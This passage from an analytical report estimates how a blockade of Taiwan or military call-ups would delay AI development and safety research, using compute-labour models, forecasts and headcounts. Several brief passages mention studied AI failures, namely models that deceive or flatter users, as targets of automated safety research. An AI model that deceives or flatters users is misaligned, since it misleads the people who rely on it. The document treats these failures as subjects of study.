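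The 3.3-fold rate may not last. Borecraft reports a projection that wafer shipments for AI accelerators will rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.8-fold a year. TSMC's packaging capacity is growing at about the same rate. Total compute has grown faster largely because each new chip does more computing. If total compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, a 90% loss would leave it 40% below trend, which is still about ten months behind.

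A reasonable guess is that a long blockade in 2026 or 2027 would cut the supply of AI chips by 90%, because Arizona cannot package the processors it makes. The loss could be smaller once it can. American developers could not get part of the remaining 10%, because Chinese companies would make those chips for the Chinese market.

A shorter blockade would do much less harm. In the zero baseline, chip output stays normal for eight weeks, so a 20-week blockade would stop it for about 12 weeks, or 23% of a year. If the long power cut also ruined the wafers in the fabs, TSMC would have to start new ones, which take roughly three months to finish if they are advanced wafers. The total loss would then be about 25 weeks of supply, or nearly half a year's. In the table, the delay is about two months in the first case and four in the second. If missiles cut supply by one-fifth for a year, the delay would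 be about six weeks.

Losing all of Taiwan's fabs, by contrast, would cause a delay that kept growing. After two years without new chips, the world would be two years behind the old trend. The number of working chips would also shrink as chips failed and could not be replaced.

These calculations assume that everyone shares the loss equally. But chips already in warehouses or on their way to customers would delay the shortage by some weeks, and the richest developers could rent or buy capacity from others. Governments might also reserve chips for their armed forces.

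### How likely is a conflict?

Experts disagree about the risk, and many of the best informed decline to estimate its probability. Cancian's team took no position on how likely a Chinese attack was, although it called war with China unlikely. Swift thought specialists spent too much time ranking scenarios by likelihood, since that depends on events nobody can foresee. He also criticized the attention on 2027. Xi Jinping reportedly wants his armed forces to be ready for a campaign against Taiwan by then, but that does not mean he plans to attack that year.

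The Strategist, a commentary site run by an Australian think tank, wrote that many observers see a high risk of Chinese action within a few years to a decade. This may conflict less with the word "unlikely" than it seems to, because an event with a 5% chance each year has a 40% chance of happening within ten years. At 2% a year, the ten-year chance is 18%. People also mean different things by "conflict", and a quarantine is presumably more likely than an invasion.

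A war that destroys Taiwan's fabs could put more of the AI chip supply at risk than a blockade, even if the war is less likely. As an invented example, suppose Taiwan supplies 90% of AI chips. If a blockade has a 2% chance each year and would eliminate half a year of Taiwan's output, the exposure is 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.9% of a year's supply. If a war has only a 0.5% chance each year but the fabs would take five years to replace, the exposure is 0.90 × 0.005 × 5, or 2.25%.

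Recent Chinese drills give some evidence of what China is preparing for. In late December 2025, China held an exercise called Justice Mission 2025 that simulated blocking routes to the ports of Kaohsiung, Keelung and Hualien, according to an American think tank that Taipei Times cited in January.

China had an unusually large number of ships at sea in November 2026, though it had not announced an exercise. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, reported that more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels were in the region at one point. An anonymous Taiwanese security official told them that this was more than in Justice Mission and that China seemed to be rehearsing a blockade. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thought the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather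 than one coordinated exercise.

Activity close to Taiwan looks less alarming. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27% fewer than in November 2025. Navy ships near Taiwan averaged 7.67 a day, also the highest of the year. The official's figure of 100 vessels is higher mostly because it covers a larger area, including many ships far out in the western Pacific.

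The readiness of China's forces is also uncertain. In *PLA Watch #27*, Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026) called the naval activity one of China's largest exercises in the region, but noted that the Communist Party had just confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers. Purges on that scale could make an invasion harder to command. They matter less for a quarantine, which the coast guard could lead. Connell recorded two Chinese coast guard "law-enforcement" patrols in November off Taiwan's east coast, where the escorted convoys arrived in CSIS's war games.

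## How far would such shocks delay AI development?

If a blockade of Taiwan cut off almost all new AI chips for a year, AI development would probably be five to seven months behind its normal course by the end of that year. A military call-up that took a tenth of a developer's staff for three months would delay its work by about a week. These figures are calculations, because no frontier developer has yet lost chips or staff on this scale.

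The length of the delay depends on how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other. The evidence on this is poor, but the answer matters less than one might expect unless the loss of either is very large. AI's growing share of research work probably matters more, because it makes developers depend less on their staff and more on their chips.

### Researchers, compute and research speed

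Economists who study AI research usually write its speed as a function of two inputs:

research speed = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

C is the compute available for research and L is researchers' labour. Both are measured relative to their normal levels, so C = 0.55 means 45% of the usual compute is missing. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute, and r describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r.

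If r is 1, the inputs replace each other perfectly, and research speed is their weighted average. If r is near zero, the formula becomes C^a × L^(1−a). Extra researchers can then make up for missing compute, but each further loss of compute takes more researchers to offset. If r is a very large negative number, neither input can replace the other, and the scarcer one limits research speed. For example, a laboratory might have enough staff to run 100 experiments a week but enough chips for only 80. Losing 10% of the staff would change nothing, because the rest could still run 90. Losing 45% of the chips would cut weekly experiments from 80 to 44.

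If a is one half and r is near zero, a 10% loss of labour reduces research speed to √0.9 = 0.949 of its normal level, a slowdown of about 5%. If the installed base of chips normally doubles each year, losing 90% of new chips for a year leaves compute 45% below its expected level. Research speed then falls to √0.55 = 0.742 of normal, a slowdown of about 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, assuming the developer starts with no spare staff or compute.

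| How well the inputs replace each other | r | 10% less labour | 45% less compute | 90% less of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 | 5% slower | 23% slower | 45% slower |
| Easily | 0.61 | 5% | 24% | 54% |
| Moderately | near 0 | 5% | 26% | 68% |
| Poorly | −1 | 5% | 29% | 82% |
| Not at all | minus infinity | 10% | 45% | 90% |

The value of r, which reflects how easily the inputs can replace each other, makes almost no difference to the damage from a 10% loss unless they cannot replace each other at all. For a 90% loss, it can double the damage, so disagreement about r matters mostly for catastrophic losses.

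Setting the weight a to one half is convenient for examples, but it probably overstates the importance of researchers and understates that of chips. If developers spend their research budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending is a good guide to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a frontier model. If compute's weight is two-thirds and r is near zero, 10% less labour slows research by only 3.5%, while 45% less compute slows it by 33%.

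### From a slower pace to a delay

The delay from a slowdown is its size multiplied by how long it lasts. If a tenth of the staff are away for three months and research runs 5% slower, the developer loses about five days. If nothing makes up for their absence and research runs 10% slower, it loses nine. Absence rates in Israel have been higher than 10% at times, but a frontier developer would have only part of its staff in any one country. A bigger problem is that the formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so it underestimates the delay when a few missing specialists hold up a whole project.

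Losing new chips takes effect more slowly. Nearly all of the normal compute remains on the first day of a blockade, and the shortfall reaches 45% only at the end of the year. With a = 0.5 and r near zero, research would run about 14% slower on average over that year, a delay of a little under two months.

Compute is also used to train models, not only to support research. Cunningham and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of its training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If training compute doubles along with the installed base, the product normally grows 3 × 2 = 6-fold in a year.

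In a year with 90% of new chips missing, training compute would grow only 1.1-fold. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to research, efficiency would improve about 2.6-fold, so the product of compute and efficiency would grow about 2.8-fold. Developers would normally make that much progress in seven months, so they would be five months behind. If compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, they would be more than six months behind, or just over seven if researchers could not make up for any of the missing compute.

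This delay is shorter than the ten-month delay in compute because better algorithms keep making the old chips more useful. A developer could also protect its largest training run by reassigning chips that serve customers or run other experiments.

The delay from then on depends on whether the fabs can still produce chips. If chip supply returned at once to the level it would otherwise have reached, training compute would catch up within a few years, but the lost research would keep AI three or four months behind where it would have been. If the fabs were destroyed and supply remained 90% down, developers would be about eleven months behind after two years, and the gap would keep growing.

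### Can researchers replace chips?

The best-known attempt to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other produced two contradictory answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a developer responds by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be fairly good substitutes.

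Whitfill and Wu found that developers had done so, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.61. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its best model, and the estimate fell to −0.10. As models grew, each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments cannot replace each other at all.

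The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. As they admit, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Neither result would change if the ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but when two estimates for the same company and year differ this much, we cannot be confident that the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

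Research published in 2026 has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, finds the evidence "mixed". Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer give some of its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

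For Chan and colleagues, the main question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably show what will work at full scale, clever researchers can get by with few chips. If they don't, researchers have to test their ideas on something close to a frontier model, and cleverness can't replace the chips they need. Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. That is probably true, but it holds for every value of r in the table, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

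Other papers simply assume an answer. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) both use the version with r near zero, although the first also considers what would change if scientists were harder to replace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that research tasks are hard to substitute for one another. It covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves experimental compute to later work, so it doesn't bear directly on the loss of a data centre.

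How quickly a laboratory loses computing power probably matters too. A laboratory that runs short of chips over a year has time to redesign its experiments and choose them more carefully, so an r near zero seems reasonable for a blockade. If a laboratory lost a data centre overnight, it would probably be closer to the bottom row of the table for the first few weeks, because it would have had no time to adapt.

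### When AI does the research

So far, L has meant people, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work, and they run on compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by defining labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the available compute can run. A compute shortage then reduces both the experiments and the AI workforce that plans and runs them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, the most specific published figure on AI's share of such work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1%. The 26% figure is the company's own estimate, and "leading" work under a person's general supervision is hard to define, but if the trend is even roughly right, it would change how a war could affect AI research.

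The next table assumes that AI systems do a given share of all research labour, that they can replace people in the rest of that labour, and that the number of AI systems doing research falls in proportion to compute. As before, a is one half and r is near zero.

| AI's share of research labour | 10% fewer staff | 45% less compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% slower | 26% slower |
| 26% | 4% | 30% |
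| 80% | 1% | 41% |
| All | no change | 45% |

If AI eventually did all the research, a military call-up would not slow it, but a chip shortage would slow it in proportion to the compute lost. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's June report, according to The Decoder, only compute limits the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of such researchers, whereas frontier developers currently employ thousands of people.

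The transition may be less smooth than the table suggests, because AI takes over some tasks faster than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering and research, and AI has moved faster in engineering. By May 2026, it was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint there. If all AI-written code has to wait for a human reviewer, losing 10% of the reviewers slows everything by 10%, twice as much as in the first row of the table. For a while, then, a developer could become more vulnerable to losing certain people, even as it needs fewer people overall.

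A shortage of chips may also matter much less once AI speeds up its own research enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculated what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI, at a time when models had gained about 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true number is probably even further below 15%.

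But the gain per point has been rising. If it passes the threshold, a developer cut off from new chips could in principle keep speeding up with the chips it already has. A blockade in 2027 might then delay AI by months, while one a few years later might hardly delay it.

Whether that is possible again depends on r. Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers and compute cannot replace each other, additional AI researchers soon run out of chips for their experiments, and an acceleration on existing chips becomes implausible. Cunningham and colleagues raise a second obstacle, which is that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. By one estimate, they have multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at frontier scale and by 1.5 at small scale. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would stop helping once training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues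 point out that developers may have found such algorithms because they were planning for larger runs. During a long shortage, developers would have good reason to look for algorithms that help without larger runs.

### Faster gains from pretraining

A sudden acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 could show that AI is already speeding up research. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models, analyses data OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

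AI assistance is one possible cause, but there are others. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, so when it solved its problems in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and had spare compute. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, raises a similar doubt about capability scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, as did Anthropic's in late 2025. The use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which reached the two companies at different times, would explain both increases without AI assistance.

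These explanations have different implications for a war. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who says much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If so, developers could keep making such gains with their existing chips during a blockade. If gw is right that OpenAI was drawing on a reserve of unused ideas and compute, a chip shortage would stop it from building up another.

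It would also be a mistake to read too much into pretraining loss alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in reply and noted that pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and work as assistants.

### Published forecasts that include war

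Few forecasts of AI timelines address war. The main exception is a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which covers AI able to do nearly all valuable human work as cheaply as people. They listed ten things that would all have to go right by 2043, estimated a probability for each, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. One of the ten was that war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would not derail development, and they gave this a 70% chance. A 30% chance of derailment is equivalent to about 1.8% a year over 20 years.

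Sanders and Allyn-Feuer expected an invasion of Taiwan to reduce the supply of AI chips for many years and so delay AI by a few years, though they did not claim that advanced AI is impossible without TSMC. The delay would matter a great deal if advanced AI had been due shortly before 2043. Critics objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer replied that Nvidia would first have to outbid Samsung's other customers and adapt its designs, and that Samsung would then need new fabs to serve TSMC's former customers. They added that if Nvidia were already using much of Samsung's capacity by then, little would be left for it to move to.

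The reply is convincing about the delay, but the paper's 0.4% figure is not. That figure also depends on a 40% chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans and a 16% chance that AI becomes cheap enough to run. Both estimates look far too low after the progress of the last three years. If AI comes much sooner than 2043, a war also has much less time to derail it. The estimate for war can be accepted even if the rest of the calculation is rejected.

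On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that when most other forecasters include a conflict with China at all, they usually assume it would be about AI. China could attack Taiwan for other reasons, and before its leaders paid serious attention to advanced AI. The post cites odds on the prediction market Manifold of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thought the first figure a bit high and had bet against it.

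The post's main example is the AI Futures Project, which produced the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China considers a blockade or invasion only in response to America's lead in compute. The group's general forecasts did not mention a possible conflict. More recent academic work has the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues discuss shortages of power and capital, cancelled data centres and political resistance, but not war. Chan and colleagues discuss war mainly as a possible result of rapid AI progress. For example, a rival state might attack to prevent another from getting too far ahead.

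Another LessWrong post includes a small simulation, built on the *AI 2027* scenario, that compares a fictional leading American developer with a fictional Chinese one after an invasion of Taiwan leaves each country with only its own chips. In the simulation, the flow of new compute to American companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18, but the US government gives the leading developer its rivals' compute, which multiplies its total by 2.5. In one version, research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the formula above with a = 1/2, r near zero and a fixed staff. In the other, it rises in proportion to compute.

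The simulation is more about which country leads than about how long AI development takes. In the square-root version, if China also stole an advanced American model, an invasion in November 2026 would cut the American lead to eight months, and one in March 2026 would cut it to three. Both dates have now passed without an invasion. The results depend heavily on assuming the theft and on assuming that China's compute grows fivefold a year even with Taiwan's fabs gone, so they show how a war might change the race but are of little use as predictions.

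### Could war speed AI up?

A government at war might treat AI as a weapon, spend heavily on it, merge the leading laboratories and push them to work faster. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes this as possible if American or Chinese leaders recognised the importance of advanced AI during the war. Such an effort would probably involve secret state projects, attacks on fabs and data centres, and even assassinations. The post also says the two countries could sabotage each other badly enough to delay advanced AI significantly.

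More money alone would do little to speed up AI development. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already spending more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Chips would be scarce during a blockade, so a bigger budget would mostly raise their price.

Merging laboratories could offset more of the compute lost to a blockade. The leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so giving them all of it would at least double their supply. If a year of blockade left the world total 45% below normal, doubling their share would give them 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 times their normal compute, enough to cancel the loss. However, no government controls all of the world's chips, and a government can take them from other users only once. Many of those chips also run products whose revenue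 pays for the research. Combining research staff would help less than combining chips, because people working on the same problem duplicate some of each other's work.

Developers could save months by shortening the tests they run before releasing a model. A state that believed its enemy was close behind would have a strong reason to accept the risk of less testing. A war over Taiwan would therefore probably delay AI worldwide, but a single state-backed project in the best-supplied country might lose little time or even gain some.

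### Adjusting a forecast for war

A reader who has a forecast that leaves out war can correct it roughly with one line of arithmetic:

adjusted chance = (1 − w) × P + w × Q

Here P is the forecast's chance that some level of AI arrives by a given date, w is the chance that a major war starts early enough to matter, and Q is the chance that this level of AI still arrives by that date if such a war happens. The simplest way to choose Q is to estimate how long a war would delay AI and use the forecast's chance for a date that much earlier.

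In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Suppose that his estimate left out war, that a war over Taiwan has a 2% chance of starting each year, and that such a war would reduce his 60% to 45%. The chance of war over two years is then about 4%, and the adjusted forecast is 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.45, or 59%. Using Manifold's 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 instead gives 57%. Even the higher risk of war changes such a near-term forecast only slightly.

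The correction is larger for later dates. Suppose a forecast gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some level by the end of 2035 and a 40% chance of reaching it two years earlier. If a war would delay AI by two years and has a 2% chance of starting each year, the chance of war by 2035 (w) is about 17%, and the adjusted chance of AI reaching that level by then is 48%. Because the forecast rises by five percentage points a year, the 50% date becomes about four months later. If w is 37%, Manifold's figure for an invasion before 2030 alone, the date becomes about nine months later. Both shifts are somewhat too large, because a war in 2034 would have little time to delay anything due in 2035.

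Whether a forecast needs adjusting for such shocks depends on what it already includes. A prediction market price should reflect the risk of war, so adjusting it would count that risk twice. A forecast that extends the trend of the last few years already includes ordinary disruptions, such as the call-ups in Israel and the strikes on Gulf data centres, because they happened during those years. It needs adjusting only for worse disruptions.

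The formula also assumes that AI doesn't affect the chance of war, which may be wrong. If Chan and colleagues are right that a government might attack a rival to keep it from getting too far ahead, war is most likely where AI is advancing fastest. The correction should then be larger for forecasts of very rapid progress, and part of the delay would come after AI had become dangerous enough to fight over.

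## Would safety work suffer more than the rest of AI development?

Safety work is research, testing and oversight intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. No study has measured how war affects it, so any comparison with the rest of AI development is an inference from who does the work, where they are, and how war has affected other researchers.

In a war, safety work would probably not lose a larger share of its people and equipment than the rest of AI development. Most safety researchers work around San Francisco or in Britain, and they depend less on new chips than the rest of the field does. The bigger risk is that developers and governments in a hurry would choose to do less safety work, by skipping tests, closing off access to models or dropping talks with rivals. If they kept doing it, a chip shortage might help, because it would slow AI development more than safety research.

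### About 1,100 people

The most recent full count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. It estimated that about 600 full-time staff were doing technical safety research and about 500 were working on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Sorting its list by type of employer gives roughly these numbers:

| Employer | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy |
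|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 90 | 20 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 |
| Universities | 131 | 53 |
| Non-profits and other companies | 332 | 331 |
| Total | 604 | 489 |

Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on the list, with 75 people across the two columns. The list doesn't give locations, but judging by the well-known head offices of most of the bigger groups, about two-fifths of the technical researchers are in the San Francisco Bay Area and a fifth are in London. Groups in China have about 45 people, or 4% of the total. The list has nobody in Taiwan or South Korea.

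These figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research to make what its author called an intuitive guess for each group. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising as the author finds groups that already existed, and calculated that the current number of technical researchers might be 50–100% too low. Some numbers are too high, though. The post lists Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 staff, but a commenter from the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

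The count of 110 safety staff at AI developers is probably too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, but a full airliner would hold two or three times 110 people. Some of the difference could come from growth or a broader definition of safety work. Either way, safety staff are a small minority of the few thousand people working at the frontier.

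Technical safety researchers may also have been a shrinking share of AI researchers even before anyone fired a missile at a data centre. Their number was growing by about 21% a year, while one commenter cited data suggesting 30–40% for researchers who make AI more capable.

### Two companies in Tel Aviv

The count leaves out Irregular and Safe Superintelligence, two companies with staff in Israel. Both would be among the safety employers most exposed to war.

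Irregular tests new models for dangerous abilities, especially hacking. Startupim, a directory of start-ups, lists 125 employees and a head office in Tel Aviv, though other directories list far fewer staff. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies Irregular works with. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reported that OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, and that Anthropic and the British government both used its method for scoring risks. Sequoia is an investor in Irregular, but the claim about OpenAI can easily be checked because those documents are public.

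Irregular seems to have still been functioning after the spring of 2026. In June it advertised a research job in Tel Aviv (*AI Researcher*, 2026), and between 26 June and 16 July it published assessments of three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show how much work it lost to the staff shortages in March.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* reported that it was recruiting many dozens of people in Tel Aviv, while Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* said it had suspended hiring. The current size of the Tel Aviv office is unclear. The second report quoted an industry executive who said there was no real separation between the two offices and everybody worked on one project. That should make it easier for staff in California to cover for absences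 in Tel Aviv.

Whether SSI counts as safety work is debatable. In its own description on Built In's *Safe Superintelligence* page, the company says it pursues safety and capabilities "in tandem" and plans to advance capabilities as fast as it can while keeping safety ahead. A war that closed its Tel Aviv office would slow both kinds of work.

A deliberately high estimate of the exposure is still small. Suppose that Irregular has 125 people, that SSI has 40 in Tel Aviv (a guess), and that all of them do safety work. They would then be 165 of about 1,265 people in the field, or 13%. If a quarter of them were away for two months, the field would lose

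0.13 × 0.25 × 2/12 ≈ 0.005

or about half a percent of a year's work.

That average assumes the timing doesn't matter, but it matters a lot for an evaluator because developers want test results in the weeks before a release. If Irregular's specialists were on military duty then, a developer could wait for them, ask another evaluator such as METR, or release the model without the results. Nvidia can't ship a platform without its networking chips, so a shortage of engineers in Yokneam would cause a visible delay. But a company can ship a model without a safety test, and outsiders might never learn that one was planned. This is probably the best reason to think that small disruptions could hurt safety work more than the rest of AI development.

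### Why war might hit safety work harder

More than half of the technical groups in the 2025 count have five people or fewer. A call-up of one reservist would remove at least a fifth of such a group, and that person may be the only one who understands one of its methods. Nearly everyone in a group that small has a critical role, and reserve duty hurt Israeli companies most when it took people in critical roles.

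About 85% of the technical safety researchers in the count work outside the frontier developers, but many of them also depend on those companies for access to the newest models, and sometimes for free computing time. A developer short of chips would have an obvious reason to cut back on access that earns no money, though this is a guess about what managers would do.

A weakness of this guess is that cutting safety work would save very little compute. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute to serve customers, 35 for training and research, and 5 for safety, and then loses 20 units. Eliminating safety work would cover a quarter of the loss, leaving 15 units to find elsewhere. Managers who understood this might decide the cut wasn't worth the trouble, though they might make it anyway in a panic.

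Outside groups could fall back on open models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. But some of the strongest are Chinese, and an American or British institute might not be allowed to use them during a war over Taiwan.

Funding could also run short for safety non-profits, many of which depend on grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for years the field's biggest funder, draws mainly on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. A war over Taiwan would presumably make technology shares crash, just when donors had other emergencies to pay for. A frontier developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could keep its safety team through a bad year more easily than a non-profit could survive one.

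Government bodies employ about an eighth of the people in the count, and a government at war would have other uses for them, since experts who test whether a model can hack a power station are useful to an army. Two of these bodies changed emphasis without any war, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on Claude also suggests that a company could be punished in wartime for refusing a military customer.

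### Why it might escape

Safety researchers mostly need laptops, an internet connection and access to a model. They have no physical materials to lose like the genetic strains that burned in Santa Cruz or the tumour samples at the Weizmann Institute. Ukraine's software companies moved their developers west within weeks, and a ten-person safety group could move faster if the border were open to them.

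The main hubs for safety work, California and London, are also far from any likely fighting. Visa rules, political disputes and recessions could still disrupt them, but those affect the whole industry. The rest of AI development relies on fab engineers in Taiwan and network designers in Israel, who are closer to likely fighting.

A chip shortage would also hurt safety work less than the rest of AI development. During a blockade, researchers could still study why an existing model lies to its users. But some safety work, such as training models in new ways to see whether they behave better, needs a lot of compute and would suffer along with everything else.

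### Can AI replace safety researchers?

Losing some safety researchers would matter less if AI systems could do their work, and AI systems already seem able to do part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the job of safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

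As the title indicates, people already understood these failures well enough to measure them. AI is much worse at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

Even the 60% is uncertain, because it amounts to about 55 correct pairs, and random guessing would average 46, typically varying by about five. In November 2026, Sarah Wang described a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, in which newer models scored around chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower. Models improved enormously at most other things in those months, so their lack of improvement here is odd. Perhaps the experts' labels are noisy, or perhaps the companies don't train for this task.

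If a war took researchers away from a safety group, AI agents could probably carry out experiments in place of the absent junior staff, but they could not yet decide which experiments are worth running. In a group of five, the founder often makes that decision.

Agents also need chips, so if half of safety research were automated, a developer short of compute would have to choose between running agents that make its models safer and running agents that make them more capable.

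### Would a delay help?

Many people who worry about AI want it to arrive later, so that safety research has longer to prepare. A war might produce a delay without anybody intending it. Whether safety work gained from it would depend on how much of that work the war also stopped. In months,

gain = delay to AI − (share of safety work lost × months it is lost for)

If a blockade of Taiwan put AI six months behind after a year and also stopped a fifth of safety work for that year, the net gain would be 6 − 0.2 × 12 = 3.6 months of extra safety research before AI reached any given level. Safety work would have to lose half its capacity for the whole year to erase that gain.

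Losing people to a military call-up would probably hurt safety work more than the rest of AI development, whereas losing chips would probably hurt it less. The delays from a call-up would be tiny, though: if a tenth of all staff were called up for three months, AI development would be delayed by about five days, and safety work by nine if it depended entirely on people.

The blockade figure probably overstates the time gained for safety work. If the fabs survived and chip supply returned to its old path, AI would end up only three or four months behind in the long run, and losing 30% of safety work for a year would cancel that gain. The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Some problems may appear only in models that don't exist yet, and six more months with older models would do little to solve them.

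Progress could also speed up sharply after a chip shortage. Developers would keep finding better methods during the shortage and could use them all at once when the chips arrived, as OpenAI may have done with its pretraining in 2026. If a war affected every developer this way, safety researchers would have some quiet months first, then face several years of change in a single year.

Haste could also hurt safety work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That is some evidence against the usual argument that no developer can slow down because its rivals won't, although restraint is easy to promise in peacetime, and OpenAI would decide for itself when it was necessary. A government that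 thought it might lose a war without better AI would be much less likely to accept a pause.

Merging the laboratories under military control could help or harm safety work. It would end the race between American companies, and a single organization could pool their safety staff and spend as long as it wanted on testing. But it would probably work in secret, and the 85% of technical safety researchers who work outside the developers would lose access to the newest models. The people left to judge a model's safety would all answer to the officials who wanted to use it. Anyone who expects a war to give safety research more time has to assume that the merger doesn't happen, or that it goes unusually well.

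### The talks between Washington and Beijing

A crisis could also cut off the government-to-government contacts meant to keep AI accidents from escalating. The US and Chinese governments spent much of 2026 rebuilding theirs.

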